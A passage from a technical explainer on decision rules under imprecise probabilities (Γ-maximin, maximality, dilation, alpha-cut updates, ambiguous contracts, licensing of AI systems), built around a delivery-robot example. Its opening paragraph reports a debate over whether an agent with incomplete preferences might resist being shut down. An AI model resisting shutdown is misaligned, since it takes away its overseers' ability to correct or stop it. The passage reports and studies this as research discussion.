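In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent only appears to keep its gaps, because it picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favored that plan. An agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody shuts it down might resist being shut down. Petersen replied that the agent has no such ranking, because it might choose differently if it faced the same options again. He agreed that the rule isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and said Thornley's proposal includes further conditions.

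Unexpected offers can make the agent's behavior more rigid. Suppose the robot has the shortcut and turns down a surprise offer of 60, as maximality permits. If someone then offers 55, the robot must refuse, because it has already turned down a better offer. It then acts like a precise Bayesian that puts the probability of "clear" at 0.8 or more, although its evidence hasn't changed and its worst case is still 20. Remembering past options protects the robot from a sure loss, but can also commit it to a risky route.

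Petersen proves a limit on this effect. If the options can be divided into groups so that each option is ranked against every other option in its group and none outside it, at least one option in each group always remains open to the agent. The robot's options can't be divided this way, because the shortcut and a certain 40 are both better than a certain 10, but neither is better than the other. A weaker result still applies to the robot. Unranked options all remain open to it if it has seen nothing better than any of them.

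### Working backward through large problems

Comparing whole plans becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. An agent that faces 20 decisions in a row, with two options each time, has more than a million plans to compare. *Backward induction* reduces the work. The agent starts with the last decisions, discards the options its rule rejects there, and carries only the remaining partial plans back to the previous decision.

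For a precise Bayesian, backward induction gives the same answer as comparing all the plans at once, provided that no event has zero probability. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, consider agents with credal sets, assuming finitely many states, each with a positive probability under every distribution in the set. They prove that the two methods always agree for maximality and E-admissibility, but can disagree for interval dominance and Γ-maximin.

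In one example of the method, a walker must decide whether to take a waterproof coat and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. The walker gives 90 percent of the weight to a best model of the weather and lets the other 10 percent follow any distribution. Working backward, the walker finds that anyone who buys the paper should follow the forecast, which leaves three of the six possible plans. Under maximality, the walker must buy the paper if it costs less than 0.58 units of utility and must not buy it if it costs more than 1.58. Between those prices, the walker may do either. A Bayesian who used only the best model would switch from buying to not buying at 1.20.

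Agreement between the methods is guaranteed if and only if the agent's rule meets four conditions:

- If two options have the same payoffs in every state that is still possible, the agent doesn't accept one and reject the other. (The exact condition is slightly weaker.)
- Removing rejected options doesn't change which of the others the agent accepts.
- If the agent rejects an option, it still rejects that option when the list grows.
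- If the agent rejects an option after some event, it also rejects any plan that includes that option, when the alternatives differ only in what they do after that event.

Minimax regret fails the third condition because adding the ferry made the robot switch to the safe route it had rejected. Interval dominance and Γ-maximin fail the fourth. For example, interval dominance rejects a certain 1 in favor of an option worth between 2 and 3. But suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its choice or some other prospect. In Huntley and Troffaes's example, the plan with the certain 1 is then worth 1 to 2, and the plan with the other option is worth 1.5 to 3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both.

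Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter because it takes little computation. Working backward with it never discards a plan that maximality would keep, so the agent can apply maximality to the shorter list at the end. Working backward with Γ-maximin, however, can leave the agent with one plan that is worse than another it has already discarded.

For maximality, the theorem guarantees that the agent starts with the right list of plans, but not that it will follow one. In the swap example, a robot working backward keeps both the shortcut and 39 at the second choice, then discards 39 at the first because 40 is better. If it forgets this and solves the second choice afresh, it may still accept 39. To avoid that, it needs to keep to its plan or remember that it could have had 40.

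The disagreement over Γ-maximin arises only when the agent observes something between its choices. If it observes nothing, each final result has a single lower expectation, and a Γ-maximin agent that looks ahead will always reach the result whose lower expectation is highest.

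## Can new information make the agent worse off?

A Γ-maximin agent that expects to observe something between its choices may pay to avoid the observation, even if the information is free. A precise Bayesian never has a reason to do this.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a precise Bayesian's expected utility. Suppose the robot puts the probability of "clear" at 0.8 and can hear a traffic report before it picks a route. Half of all reports are good and raise the probability to 0.95, and the rest are bad and lower it to 0.65.

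| | Good report | Bad report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Safe route | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Better route | 90 | 40 | 65 |

Without the report, the robot has to choose one route for both cases, so it can expect at most 60. With the report, it can choose the better route in each case and expect 65. Listening can't lower the expected value, because the robot could always take the same route whatever it heard. Listening raises it if some report would change the robot's choice. A bad report lowers the robot's expectation from 60 to 40, but taking the shortcut anyway would be worth only 30.

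*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) sets out the conditions under which free evidence cannot lower an agent's expected utility. The agent must maximize expected utility under one distribution and update by Bayes' rule, and learning must not change its options or their payoffs. Being told who the murderer is in a detective novel violates the last condition, because it makes the book less enjoyable to read. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends this result to some kinds of evidence that the agent isn't sure of.

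### A coin and an unknown claim

Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin where the agent can't see it. The agent also knows nothing about a certain claim, unrelated to the coin, so it admits every probability *q* from 0 to 1 that the claim is true. A referee announces "match" if the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or if it landed tails and the claim is false. Otherwise the referee announces "no match".

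The probability of a match is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½, whatever *q* is. Bayes' rule then gives

P(heads | match) = ½*q* / ½ = *q*

P(heads | no match) = 1 − *q*.

Before the announcement, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. After either announcement, it could be anything from 0 to 1. This is dilation, which also made the robot abandon its plan when it saw the lamp at the depot.

Suppose the agent can pay 40 for a bet that returns 100 on heads. Before the announcement, the bet is worth 50 − 40 = 10. Afterwards, it is worth between −40 and 60, depending on *q*, so a Γ-maximin agent declines it and gets nothing. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 10 not to hear the referee. This makes it exploitable, because it could have listened and taken the bet anyway, which is worth 10 on average whatever *q* is. A precise Bayesian with *q* = 0.9 would want to listen, because it would then bet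 only after "match", when the bet is worth 50, and so expect 25 overall.

### When ranges dilate

An observation dilates a claim if every possible result lowers the claim's lowest probability and raises its highest. This can't happen with a single distribution, because the prior probability is then an average of the probabilities after each result. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) calls the effect a "uniform loss of precision" and notes that it conflicts with Good's result.

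The two statisticians had published general conditions for dilation in 1993, which Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, summarize. Dilation is certain if two things are true of every possible result:

- At least one distribution that gives the claim its lowest probability treats the result as evidence against the claim.
- At least one distribution that gives the claim its highest probability treats the result as evidence for it.

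In the coin example, every distribution gives heads a probability of ½. "Match" is evidence for heads if *q* is above ½ and against heads if *q* is below ½, and the reverse is true of "no match".

Dilation also requires each result to raise the claim's probability under some of the distributions and lower it under others. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a more exact general condition, but Nielsen and Stewart disproved it with a counterexample. In it, a claim has a probability between 0.25 and 0.63. One result changes the range to 0.27–0.83 and the other to 0.06–0.92. The proposed condition holds, but this isn't dilation because the first result raises the lower limit. A designer with a short list of possible observations can check for dilation by calculating the range after each one.

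More data may not eliminate dilation. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some models it still occurs as the amount of data grows without limit.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that the wider range reflects real ignorance. Once the referee says "match", the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, and the agent knows nothing about the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the ranges leave out some of what the agent knows. For example, after "match", a $100 ticket on heads and a $100 ticket on the claim being false are together worth exactly $100, although each alone could be worth anything from $0 to $100.

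This defends the agent's beliefs well, but it doesn't justify declining the bet, because a plan to always take it is worth 10 under every distribution in the set. A critic of dilation therefore has to say whether the problem is the update or the decision rule.

### Bradley and Steele's answer

Bradley and Steele accept the updating method and attribute the problem to the decision rule. They too picture the credal set as a committee. In the coin example, a member sure that the claim is true would bet only after "match", and one sure that it is false would bet only after "no match". Each would expect 30 from listening. By Good's theorem, every member would be willing to listen if it could make the later choice alone. But the committee makes that choice together, and under Γ-maximin it will decline the bet after either announcement. Knowing this, all the members agree to pay not to hear the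 announcement.

Under maximality, the committee may accept or decline the bet after either announcement. For the member who is sure that the claim is true, listening could be worth 30, 10, 0 or −20, depending on what the committee does later, while not listening is worth 10. Neither choice is sure to be better, so maximality permits both, and it still permits not listening even if doing so slightly lowers the payoff.

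Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits an agent to accept free information. Whatever the agent learns, the option that is best under a given distribution remains permitted, because no other option can beat it under every distribution. So for each distribution, at least one possible result of learning is no worse than not learning. They conclude that a rational agent's rule may permit it to avoid free evidence but must never require it to. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this standard, but Γ-maximin doesn't.

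They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. A rule that ranks every option but assigns value to hedging will sometimes require the agent to give up value to avoid information. For example, suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the robot must take the ferry or may choose between the shortcut and the safe route. A Γ-maximin robot that chooses before seeing the result picks the shortcut as a hedge against the ferry. If it sees the result first, it takes the safe route when it can, which lowers the worst case of its plan from 42 to 28, so it would give up as much as 14 to avoid seeing the result.

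Maximality doesn't force an agent to pay to avoid information, because it leaves some options unranked. But an agent that chooses at random among the permitted options will still sometimes pay.

### When to ignore an observation

Another response is to change how the agent updates. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor who learns a patient's address before deciding whether the patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows how common each disease is among such patients but does not know how either is related to the address.

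Suppose 5 percent of patients have tuberculosis and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If the doctor updates every distribution on the patient's address, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the address is. Tossing a coin between the two diagnoses then has the best worst case, but it is wrong half the time. A doctor who ignores the address and diagnoses flu is wrong 5 percent of the time.

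Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation gives the best worst-case result if the agent knows the exact probabilities of the facts that matter, allows for every possible link between those facts and the observation, and receives payoffs that don't depend on the observation. One possibility is that there is no link, and then no use of the address can beat always diagnosing flu.

A Bayesian doctor could assign a prior to the possible links between address and disease. Good's theorem guarantees that using the address does no harm when judged by that prior, but the prior may be only a convenient default. Suppose the tuberculosis rate is 45 percent, there are two neighborhoods, and the doctor uses a flat prior. After one tuberculosis patient from the north side, the doctor gives the next north-side patient a 52 percent chance of tuberculosis and changes the diagnosis. Grünwald and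 Halpern show that with few cases, this approach can do worse than ignoring the address. With many cases, it does almost as well as ignoring the address in the worst case and usually much better.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* why updating can make an agent abandon its plan. They compare two games against a bookie who picks a distribution from the agent's set. If the bookie must pick before the observation, the agent should follow the plan that was best at the start. If the bookie can wait until after the observation, the agent should update every distribution in the set and choose the action with the best new worst case.

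In the first game, the bookie must fix *q* before the referee speaks, so the bet on heads is worth 10. In the second, the bookie can pick *q* = 0 after "match" and *q* = 1 after "no match". Heads is then impossible whatever the referee says, so the agent should decline the bet. An agent that plans for the first game and then updates as if it were playing the second will plan to take the bet and then decline it. To decide which game applies, a designer can ask whether anything in the agent's surroundings could react to what the agent has just seen.

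The conflict disappears if the set is rectangular, meaning that it includes every combination of what might be true after each observation. The coin set isn't rectangular because it excludes the case in which heads is impossible after both announcements. Adding the missing combinations would make the agent consistent, but it would also discard the agent's knowledge that the coin is fair. The probability of heads would then range from 0 to 1 before the referee spoke, so the agent would decline the bet from the start.

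Sometimes the agent should neither ignore the observation nor update every distribution. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. The player picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the player switch to the remaining door. The player doesn't know how the host chooses when both other doors hide goats. Grünwald and Halpern add a very small penalty for switching. Before the host opens a door, the best plan is still to switch every time, which finds the car two times in three. A player who ignores the host sticks with door 1 to avoid the penalty and finds the car one time in three. A player who updates every distribution and chooses by the worst case switches only about half the time and finds the car about half the time.

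### Ranges that never narrow

Updating every distribution can also cause *inertia*, in which a range stays too wide even after a lot of evidence. Peden and colleagues describe an agent that starts with every possible prior for a coin's bias and sees 100 heads in a row. Its probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1.

The same thing happens to a robot that knows nothing about the shortcut and then sees it clear for 100 days. Some priors in its set are too strong for that data to change much. For example, a prior equivalent to having seen one clear day and 9,999 blocked ones puts the chance of "clear" at only 101/10,100, or 1 percent, after those 100 days. For any amount of data, the set includes even stronger priors. A narrower range can be just as inert if evidence doesn't change the distributions at its ends.

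A designer can leave out the priors that respond least to evidence. Suppose the set runs from a prior equivalent to 99 imaginary clear days and one blocked day to the reverse. The robot's probability of a clear day then ranges from 0.01 to 0.99 at the start and from 0.505 to 0.995 after 100 clear days. The robot learns, but under Γ-maximin it would need more than 230 clear days in a row before it took the shortcut. The limits of the set also reflect the designer's choice rather than evidence. Peden and colleagues add that any such set makes the agent certain in advance that an endless series of coin tosses will include at least one head.

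### The alpha-cut update

The *alpha-cut* update deals with inertia by discarding distributions that predicted the evidence badly. The designer sets a number α between 0 and 1. After an observation, the agent drops any distribution that assigned the observation a probability below α times the highest probability assigned to it by any distribution in the set.

With α = 0.75, a robot that starts with every prior can learn very quickly. After one clear day, it drops every distribution that gave "clear" a probability below 0.75. The shortcut is now worth at least 50, so a Γ-maximin robot takes it. Peden and colleagues think this is too fast. An agent that saw a coin land heads once would rule out that the coin is fair, although a fair coin lands heads half the time.

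In the version they examine, the range then stays at 0.75 to 1 however many more heads follow, as long as no tails appear. The agent judges each toss separately, so a distribution that always gives heads a probability of 0.75 passes every time. If the agent judged 100 heads as a single piece of evidence, it would drop that distribution, which gives 100 heads in a row a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion.

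More seriously, the agent can accept a sure loss. Peden and colleagues give an example in which it starts with the narrower set described above, for heads and tails instead of clear and blocked days, and sees three heads and one tail. When it considers a bet on heads, it drops the distributions that make heads least likely and gets a range of 0.74 to 0.98. When it considers a bet on tails, it drops the ones that make tails least likely and gets a range of 0.72 to 0.96. It will therefore pay $60 for a $100 ticket on heads and another $60 for a $100 ticket on tails, spending $120 to collect $100. The agent could avoid this loss by using one reduced set for both bets, because the lowest expected values over a single set are always coherent.

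Using one set doesn't prevent losses over time. Suppose the robot keeps two models of a lamp at the depot. In the first, the lamp is green on 90 percent of mornings, and the shortcut is clear exactly when it is green. In the second, the lamp is green on half of mornings, and the shortcut is clear exactly when it is amber. The probability of "clear" is therefore 0.9 or 0.5, and the robot will sell a $100 ticket on "clear" for $91. If the lamp is green, the robot drops the second model, because 0.5 is less than 0.75 × 0.9. If it is amber, the robot drops the first, because 0.1 is less than 0.75 × 0.5. Either way, the robot becomes certain that the shortcut is clear and will buy the ticket back for $99, which makes a sure loss of $8.

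Seamus Bradley, who defended the alpha-cut update in 2022, suggested three replies. The designer can lower α, accept some incoherence in return for faster learning, or have the agent judge its series of bets as a whole. Nobody knows whether a low enough α always prevents a sure loss, and lowering it slows learning. Peden and colleagues point out that judging the whole series requires the agent to remember its past bets, which a precise Bayesian doesn't need to do.

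The alpha-cut update doesn't prevent dilation either. In the coin example, every distribution gives "match" a probability of ½, so the agent drops none of them.

### What each method gives up

This table compares the methods on two tests: whether the agent takes the bet on heads after the referee speaks, and which route the robot takes after 100 clear days if it started with every prior.

| Method | Bet on heads | Route | Main cost |
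|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin, updating every distribution | Declines | Safe route | Pays up to 10 not to hear the referee |
| Maximality, updating every distribution | Either | Either | May still pay to avoid information |
| Γ-maximin, ignoring observations | Accepts | Safe route | Never learns |
| Γ-maximin with a rectangular set | Declines | Safe route | Discards the fact that the coin is fair |
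| Γ-maximin with the alpha-cut update | Declines | Shortcut | May accept a sure loss |
| Γ-maximin, keeping to its first plan | Accepts | Safe route | Must remember its whole plan |
| Precise Bayesian with flat priors | Accepts | Shortcut | Relies on priors it may be unable to justify |

Keeping to the first plan stops the agent from accepting a loss to avoid information, but it doesn't prevent inertia. If the chance of "clear" could be anything, the plan with the best worst case is to take the safe route whatever the agent observes. Γ-maximin rejects a plan to take the shortcut after 100 clear days because that plan would lower the expected value if the true chance were just below 0.7. The loss would be less than a trillionth of a point, because 100 clear days in a row would then be extremely unlikely. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid the problem by giving a small weight to the separate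 hypothesis that the chance is at least 0.75. A weight of one in a thousand is enough to make it take the shortcut after 100 clear days, but the designer must supply that weight.

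## Can other parties profit from the agent's caution?

An agent that sticks to its original plan has no reason to pay to avoid information, but another party can still design an offer around the agent's decision rule. In that case, how well caution works depends on what the other party wants.

### Facing an opponent

Caution works best in a zero-sum game. Suppose a saboteur wants the delivery robot to do as badly as possible and decides each day whether to block the shortcut. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability 4/9 and the ferry with probability 5/9, it averages 44.4 even if the saboteur knows these probabilities. The robot can't guarantee itself more, because the saboteur can block the shortcut at the least favorable rate, on a random 5 days in 18. This average is the *value* of the game, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options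 has one. Kosoy's bandit learners aim for the same kind of guarantee.

The robot has to keep each day's draw secret. If the saboteur could see the robot's route before acting, the robot could guarantee only the safe route's 40. A precise Bayesian that always takes the shortcut because it estimates a 0.8 chance of "clear" gets −100 every day once the saboteur notices. But if there is no saboteur and the shortcut is always clear, the cautious robot averages 44.4 when it could have had 100.

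### Bargaining over a permit

The guarantee also holds when the robot deals with a party that has other aims, but the guaranteed amount may be far below what the robot could have obtained. Suppose the robot holds a permit for the shortcut, the other routes are closed, and the chance of "clear" is between 0.6 and 0.9. A trader offers a fixed payment for the permit. In the worst case, where the chance is 0.6, using the permit is worth 20, so a Γ-maximin robot accepts 21. A Bayesian robot that estimates the chance at 0.8 would value the permit at 60 and refuse anything less.

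In a zero-sum game against a skilled opponent, the robot could not have expected more than its guarantee. Here the trader might have paid 50, but a trader who knows the robot's rule has no reason to offer that much. The sale does raise the robot's worst case by 1, so it works as insurance, but at a very high price.

### Contracts that leave the payment rule open

The other party to a contract may also choose the set of possibilities that the agent worries about. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies an employer who sees a worker's results but not their effort. The employer can leave open which of several payment rules applies, for example through vague wording or fine print. The worker then judges each action by the rule that pays least for it.

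One of their examples, with the numbers multiplied by 40, can be adapted to the robot. A shop hires it to deliver one parcel a day to a customer who is equally likely to live in the north or the south of the city. Preparing for one area costs the robot 10, and it then delivers only if the customer lives there. Preparing for both costs 30 and guarantees delivery. Each delivery is worth 80 to the shop.

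If the shop pays the same amount *t* for every delivery, the robot earns *t* − 30 by preparing for both areas and *t*/2 − 10 by preparing for one. It prepares for both only if *t* is at least 40. The shop therefore pays 40, and the robot makes a profit of 10.

Now the shop offers 60 for deliveries in one area and nothing in the other, without revealing which area pays.

| Robot's preparation | Profit if north pays | Profit if south pays | Worst case |
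|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North only | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| South only | −10 | 20 | −10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between north and south | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the robot can't randomize, preparing for both areas is as good as any other option, and a tiny bonus would make it better than every alternative. The shop gets the same work for an average of 30 instead of 40. The shop's threat to use either rule is credible because both rules cost it 30 on average when the robot prepares for both areas.

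A precise Bayesian would not do the full work at this price. It must give at least one area a probability of at least 1/2 of being the one that pays, so preparing for that area alone is worth at least 5.

The coin toss in the last row also removes the shop's advantage. It earns the robot 5 whichever rule applies, so the robot no longer prepares for both areas. More generally, Dütting and colleagues prove that if the worker can randomize among actions, then for every ambiguous contract there is an ordinary one that produces the same behavior and the same payoffs for both sides. Their proof treats the worker's choice of action and the employer's choice of rule as a zero-sum game. In the example, the shop has to pay an average of 40 again.

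The robot must follow the result of the coin toss, as with the toss between the shortcut and the ferry. Economists disagree about whether a mental coin toss removes ambiguity for a person, but a designer can ensure that a toss does so for a program by making the program carry out the result.

Without randomization, ambiguity can multiply the employer's profit by up to *n* − 1 when the worker has *n* possible actions and no result harms the employer. If some results do harm the employer, the multiple has no limit. With only two actions, the employer gains nothing from ambiguity. The worker can also benefit. In one example, the ambiguous contract raises the employer's payoff from 3 to 4 and the worker's from 0 to 0.2, because it makes a more productive action worthwhile.

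An agent that can't randomize could insist on a type of contract that protects it from deliberate ambiguity about pay. Dütting and colleagues prove that a class of payment rules gives this protection exactly when, for any two rules in the class, one pays at least as much as the other for every result. The lowest-paying rule is then the worst case for every action, so the agent can treat it as the whole contract. Contracts that pay a fixed share of the value produced pass this test, even if the share is uncertain. Contracts that add a base fee can fail it, because a rule with a high fee and a small share can pay more for poor results and less for good ones than a rule with a low fee and a large share.

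### Sales and messages

Sellers can use the same tactic. Dütting and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Di Tillio, Kos and Messner in which a seller leaves an ambiguity-averse buyer uncertain about which of several sales procedures applies. As the number of possible buyer types grows, the seller can come arbitrarily close to taking the entire gain from trade.

Someone who controls information may also benefit from being unclear. In a *persuasion game*, a sender commits to a rule for what to say in each situation, and a receiver hears the message and acts. An ambiguous sender leaves open which of several rules it is following. For the preferences that Cheng's *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) considers, the sender can gain from this ambiguity only if the receiver doesn't keep to its plans or is more averse to ambiguity than the sender.

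Keeping to a plan therefore helps but isn't a complete defense. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) prove that when receivers keep to their plans, the sender never gains if the receiver has only two actions. With more actions, the sender can gain only if it can split a rule whose advice the receiver would follow into two rules that both sides rank in the same order. In one class of games with at least three actions, the conditions for a gain almost always hold. This tactic therefore can't exploit a robot that keeps to its plan and chooses only between the shortcut and the safe route, but it could if the ferry were added as a third option.

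### Do cautious investors keep their wealth?

Even if nobody designs an offer to exploit it, a cautious agent may lose ground to others in a market. Suppose two investors bet on the shortcut every day, each dividing all its wealth between "clear" and "blocked" in proportion to the probabilities it acts on. The true chance of "clear" is 0.8. One investor uses that number, while the other cautiously acts as if it were 0.6. Whatever the prices, the cautious investor's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 on a clear day and by 0.4/0.2 = 2 on a blocked one. After eight clear days and two blocked ones, it has fallen to

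0.75⁸ × 2² = 0.40

of its starting level. A Bayesian who mistakenly believed in 0.6 would lose wealth at the same rate.

Condie (2008) applied this reasoning to investors who use Γ-maximin in *Living with ambiguity*. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) explain in *Survival with Ambiguity* that such an investor always trades like an expected-utility investor with some single probability distribution, which is wrong unless the investor is fully insured. Full insurance is possible in the long run only if the economy has no lasting *aggregate risk*, meaning risk to its total output. Beker adds a second condition in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, that the true distribution must lie inside the investor's credal set and not on its edge.

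Guerdjikova and Sciubba object that this comparison is uneven, since the expected-utility investors know the true distribution and the cautious ones don't. They also consider Γ-maximin an extreme form of caution. In their own model, all investors know which distributions are possible and how likely each is, and all are equally patient. The cautious investors use *smooth* ambiguity aversion, which values an option at

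φ⁻¹(μ₁φ(E₁) + … + μₙφ(Eₙ)),

where Eᵢ is the option's expected value under distribution *i*, μᵢ is the probability of that distribution, and φ is a curve that flattens as values rise. If the robot thinks that chances of 0.6 and 0.9 are equally likely and φ is the natural logarithm, the shortcut is worth √(20 × 80) = 40. A Bayesian would value it at 50.

This kind of caution distorts the probabilities an investor acts on, but it can also make the investor save more. With a logarithmic φ, ambiguity aversion becomes stronger as wealth falls, so the investor saves most when close to ruin. This extra saving can make up for the distorted probabilities. With an exponential φ, the aversion doesn't depend on wealth, and the extra saving disappears.

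| Cautious investors | Conditions | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Lasting aggregate risk | Lose their wealth |
| Γ-maximin | Fully insured, truth inside the credal set | Can survive, but don't affect prices |
| Smooth, exponential φ | Aggregate risk, and ambiguity that never fades | Vanish in expectation |
| Smooth, logarithmic φ | The same | Survive with positive probability and affect prices |
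| Smooth, any φ | No aggregate risk, or a distribution that investors can learn | Survive, but don't affect prices |

Other assumptions can reverse the result. In *Do Markets Prove Pessimists Right?* (Eichberger and Guerdjikova, 2017), investors form their expectations from past observations. If their memories are long and they perceive little ambiguity, only the pessimists survive. *Ambiguity aversion in the long run* (Araujo, da Silva and Faro, 2016) finds that ambiguity aversion can persist in markets that allow bankruptcy but penalize it, as long as investors' average beliefs converge.

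These theorems are about model economies, and most compare cautious investors with rivals who already have correct beliefs. Under deep uncertainty, no one can be confident of having correct beliefs, so the theorems are weak evidence that a designer should choose a single probability. They are better evidence that a cautious trading agent should insure itself fully or save more when its wealth is low.

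### Steering the agent with added models

A more direct way to profit from a Γ-maximin agent is to change its credal set. With the range 0.6 to 0.9, the robot's worst cases for the shortcut, the ferry and the safe route are 20, 16 and 40, so it takes the safe route. The ferry company then persuades it to add a model in which a flood makes the safe route worth −50 and blocks the shortcut, while the ferry is still worth 160. The worst cases become −100, 16 and −50, so the robot takes the ferry. If the flood story is false, the robot's true worst case has fallen from 40 to 16.

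An agent using Γ-maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. An outsider can therefore make it choose a favored option by adding, for each rival, a model in which the rival does worse than the favored option's current worst case and the favored option does not. The models don't have to be likely, because Γ-maximin ignores how likely they are.

A Bayesian is harder to steer with modest claims. If it starts with the estimate 0.8 and gives the flood model a probability of 1 percent, the shortcut is worth 58.4 and the ferry 33.3, so it still takes the shortcut. But if the ferry company says that a flood would cost 3,000 on either road, the shortcut's value falls to 29.4 and the Bayesian switches to the ferry too. Limiting how bad any outcome can be would protect the Bayesian but not the Γ-maximin robot.

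Maximality and E-admissibility also offer some protection, because enlarging the credal set can only add to the options they permit. An outsider who enlarges it can't force the robot to take the ferry, but can make the ferry a permitted option and hope that the robot's way of breaking ties selects it.

A designer has several possible defenses, though the case for them rests on argument and small examples instead of a general proof:

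- **Restrict who can add models.** The robot could ignore models from anyone who profits from its choice, but it would then also ignore a ferry company's honest flood warning.
- **Require evidence.** The robot could drop models that predict its past observations badly, as the alpha-cut update does. A model with floods on 10 percent of days gives 100 dry days a probability of about 3 in 100,000, so the robot would drop it. But a model in which the first flood comes next week fits the past perfectly. Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on models of this kind.
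- **Limit the weight of each model.** An infra-Bayesian robot could treat the flood as a separate hypothesis with a weight of 1 percent. The safe route would then score 39.1, the shortcut 18.8 and the ferry 17.4, so the robot would stay on the safe route. The designer must also limit how large a loss a model can claim.

### Paying forecasters for honest ranges

The robot could also pay outsiders for the accuracy of their forecasts. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed that no ordinary scoring rule makes reporting an honest range the single best choice. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a stronger result for forecasters who prefer one report to another only if it is at least as good under every distribution they consider possible. For these forecasters, a rule that never penalizes honesty must give every report the same score.

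Two forecasters illustrate the proof. One is sure that the probability is 0.8, and the other considers every probability possible. The first has no reason to lie only if a report of 0.8 scores at least as well as "anything is possible" when the probability is 0.8. The second has no reason to lie only if "anything is possible" scores at least as well as every other report at every probability, including 0.8. The two reports must therefore score the same when the probability is 0.8, and similar comparisons cover all other reports.

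Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by having the decision maker say in advance how it will use the range. The forecaster then receives a fixed fee plus a share of the decision maker's utility. If the robot announces that it uses Γ-maximin, the forecaster can't earn more by lying, but some lies earn just as much as the truth. For example, the robot takes the safe route whether the forecaster reports "0.6 to 0.9" or exactly 0.6, so the forecaster's pay is the same. They prove that some dishonest report always does as well as the honest one if the announced rule is fixed and respects unanimous preferences among the distributions.

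Randomization solves the problem. After receiving the forecaster's range, the robot draws random weights for its two ends, acts on the resulting single probability, and pays the forecaster a share of the payoff. The forecaster knows how the robot draws the weights but not which weights it will draw. Because any weights are possible, misreporting either end lowers the forecaster's expected pay. Singh and colleagues prove that an honest range is then the only optimal report, and a simulation with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 agrees.

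The proof requires decisions in which different probabilities lead to different best actions. A choice between two routes doesn't qualify, since 0.8 and 0.85 both favor the shortcut, but a choice of how much to bet could. The method also gives up Γ-maximin. If the weights on 0.6 and 0.9 were drawn uniformly, the robot would take the shortcut two times in three. Finally, the theorem assumes that forecasters care only about their pay and judge their reports by the robot's random weights, so it doesn't protect the robot from a ferry company that earns more from selling tickets than from forecasting honestly.

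### Regulating providers who can mix models

Randomizing protected the cautious party in the contract example, but a party that wants to get around a rule can also randomize. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who can test a company's AI system but can't look inside it. The company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a license that caps its earnings according to the test results. The regulator wants every company that meets the requirement to expect a profit, and every other company to expect none and stay out.

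Suppose a city requires delivery robots to succeed on at least 75 percent of trips in each of two areas. Model A succeeds on 95 percent in the north and 60 percent in the south, and model B does the reverse, so both fail the requirement. But a company that picks one of them at random for each trip succeeds on 77.5 percent in both areas, which meets it. Under any license, this company's expected earnings are the average of what it would earn with A alone and with B alone. If companies using only A or only B can't expect to earn back the license fee, this company can't either. The city therefore has to exclude a compliant company or admit a non-compliant one.

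Singh and colleagues prove that a set of licenses can achieve the regulator's goal if and only if the test-result distributions that break the requirement form a credal set. Because the set is convex, mixing prohibited systems never produces a permitted one. If the set is also closed, then for any compliant company there is a license whose average payout exceeds the fee for that company but not for any noncompliant company.

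A minimum for an overall average passes this test. A checklist usually doesn't, because a company that fails any item is prohibited, and the set of prohibited systems is then rarely convex. The regulator can prohibit all mixtures of prohibited systems, which excludes some compliant companies, or replace the checklist with a weighted average. The mixture in the delivery example isn't obviously an evasion, since it serves the worse-off area better than either model alone. But a city can't admit it through licenses like these without also admitting A or B.

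In one experiment, a regulator prohibited three distributions over three outcomes and tested each company against them one at a time. A company that mixed the three equally obtained a license, because its results matched none of them. Testing against the whole credal set deterred the company. In another experiment, the regulator wanted to exclude classifiers that identified birds by the background of the photograph. The entry fee was 15 and earnings were capped at 250. A classifier trained to rely less on the background reached the cap, while one that relied on it never earned back the fee.

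These licenses work only through incentives. They rely on a company knowing how its system will perform and wanting to maximize its expected earnings from the license, so they may not deter a company willing to accept a loss to get its system into use.

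## What caution costs and saves in tests of artificial agents

The evidence in earlier sections for the drawbacks of caution comes mostly from theorems and small worked examples. Researchers have also compared cautious programs with precise Bayesian ones over thousands of simulated decisions. In a betting game, the cautious programs earned less and were no better at avoiding losses. In a game with a hidden trap, caution prevented most of the disasters that occurred with a badly mistaken Bayesian program, but it greatly reduced performance when there was no trap.

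### Betting on a coin of unknown bias

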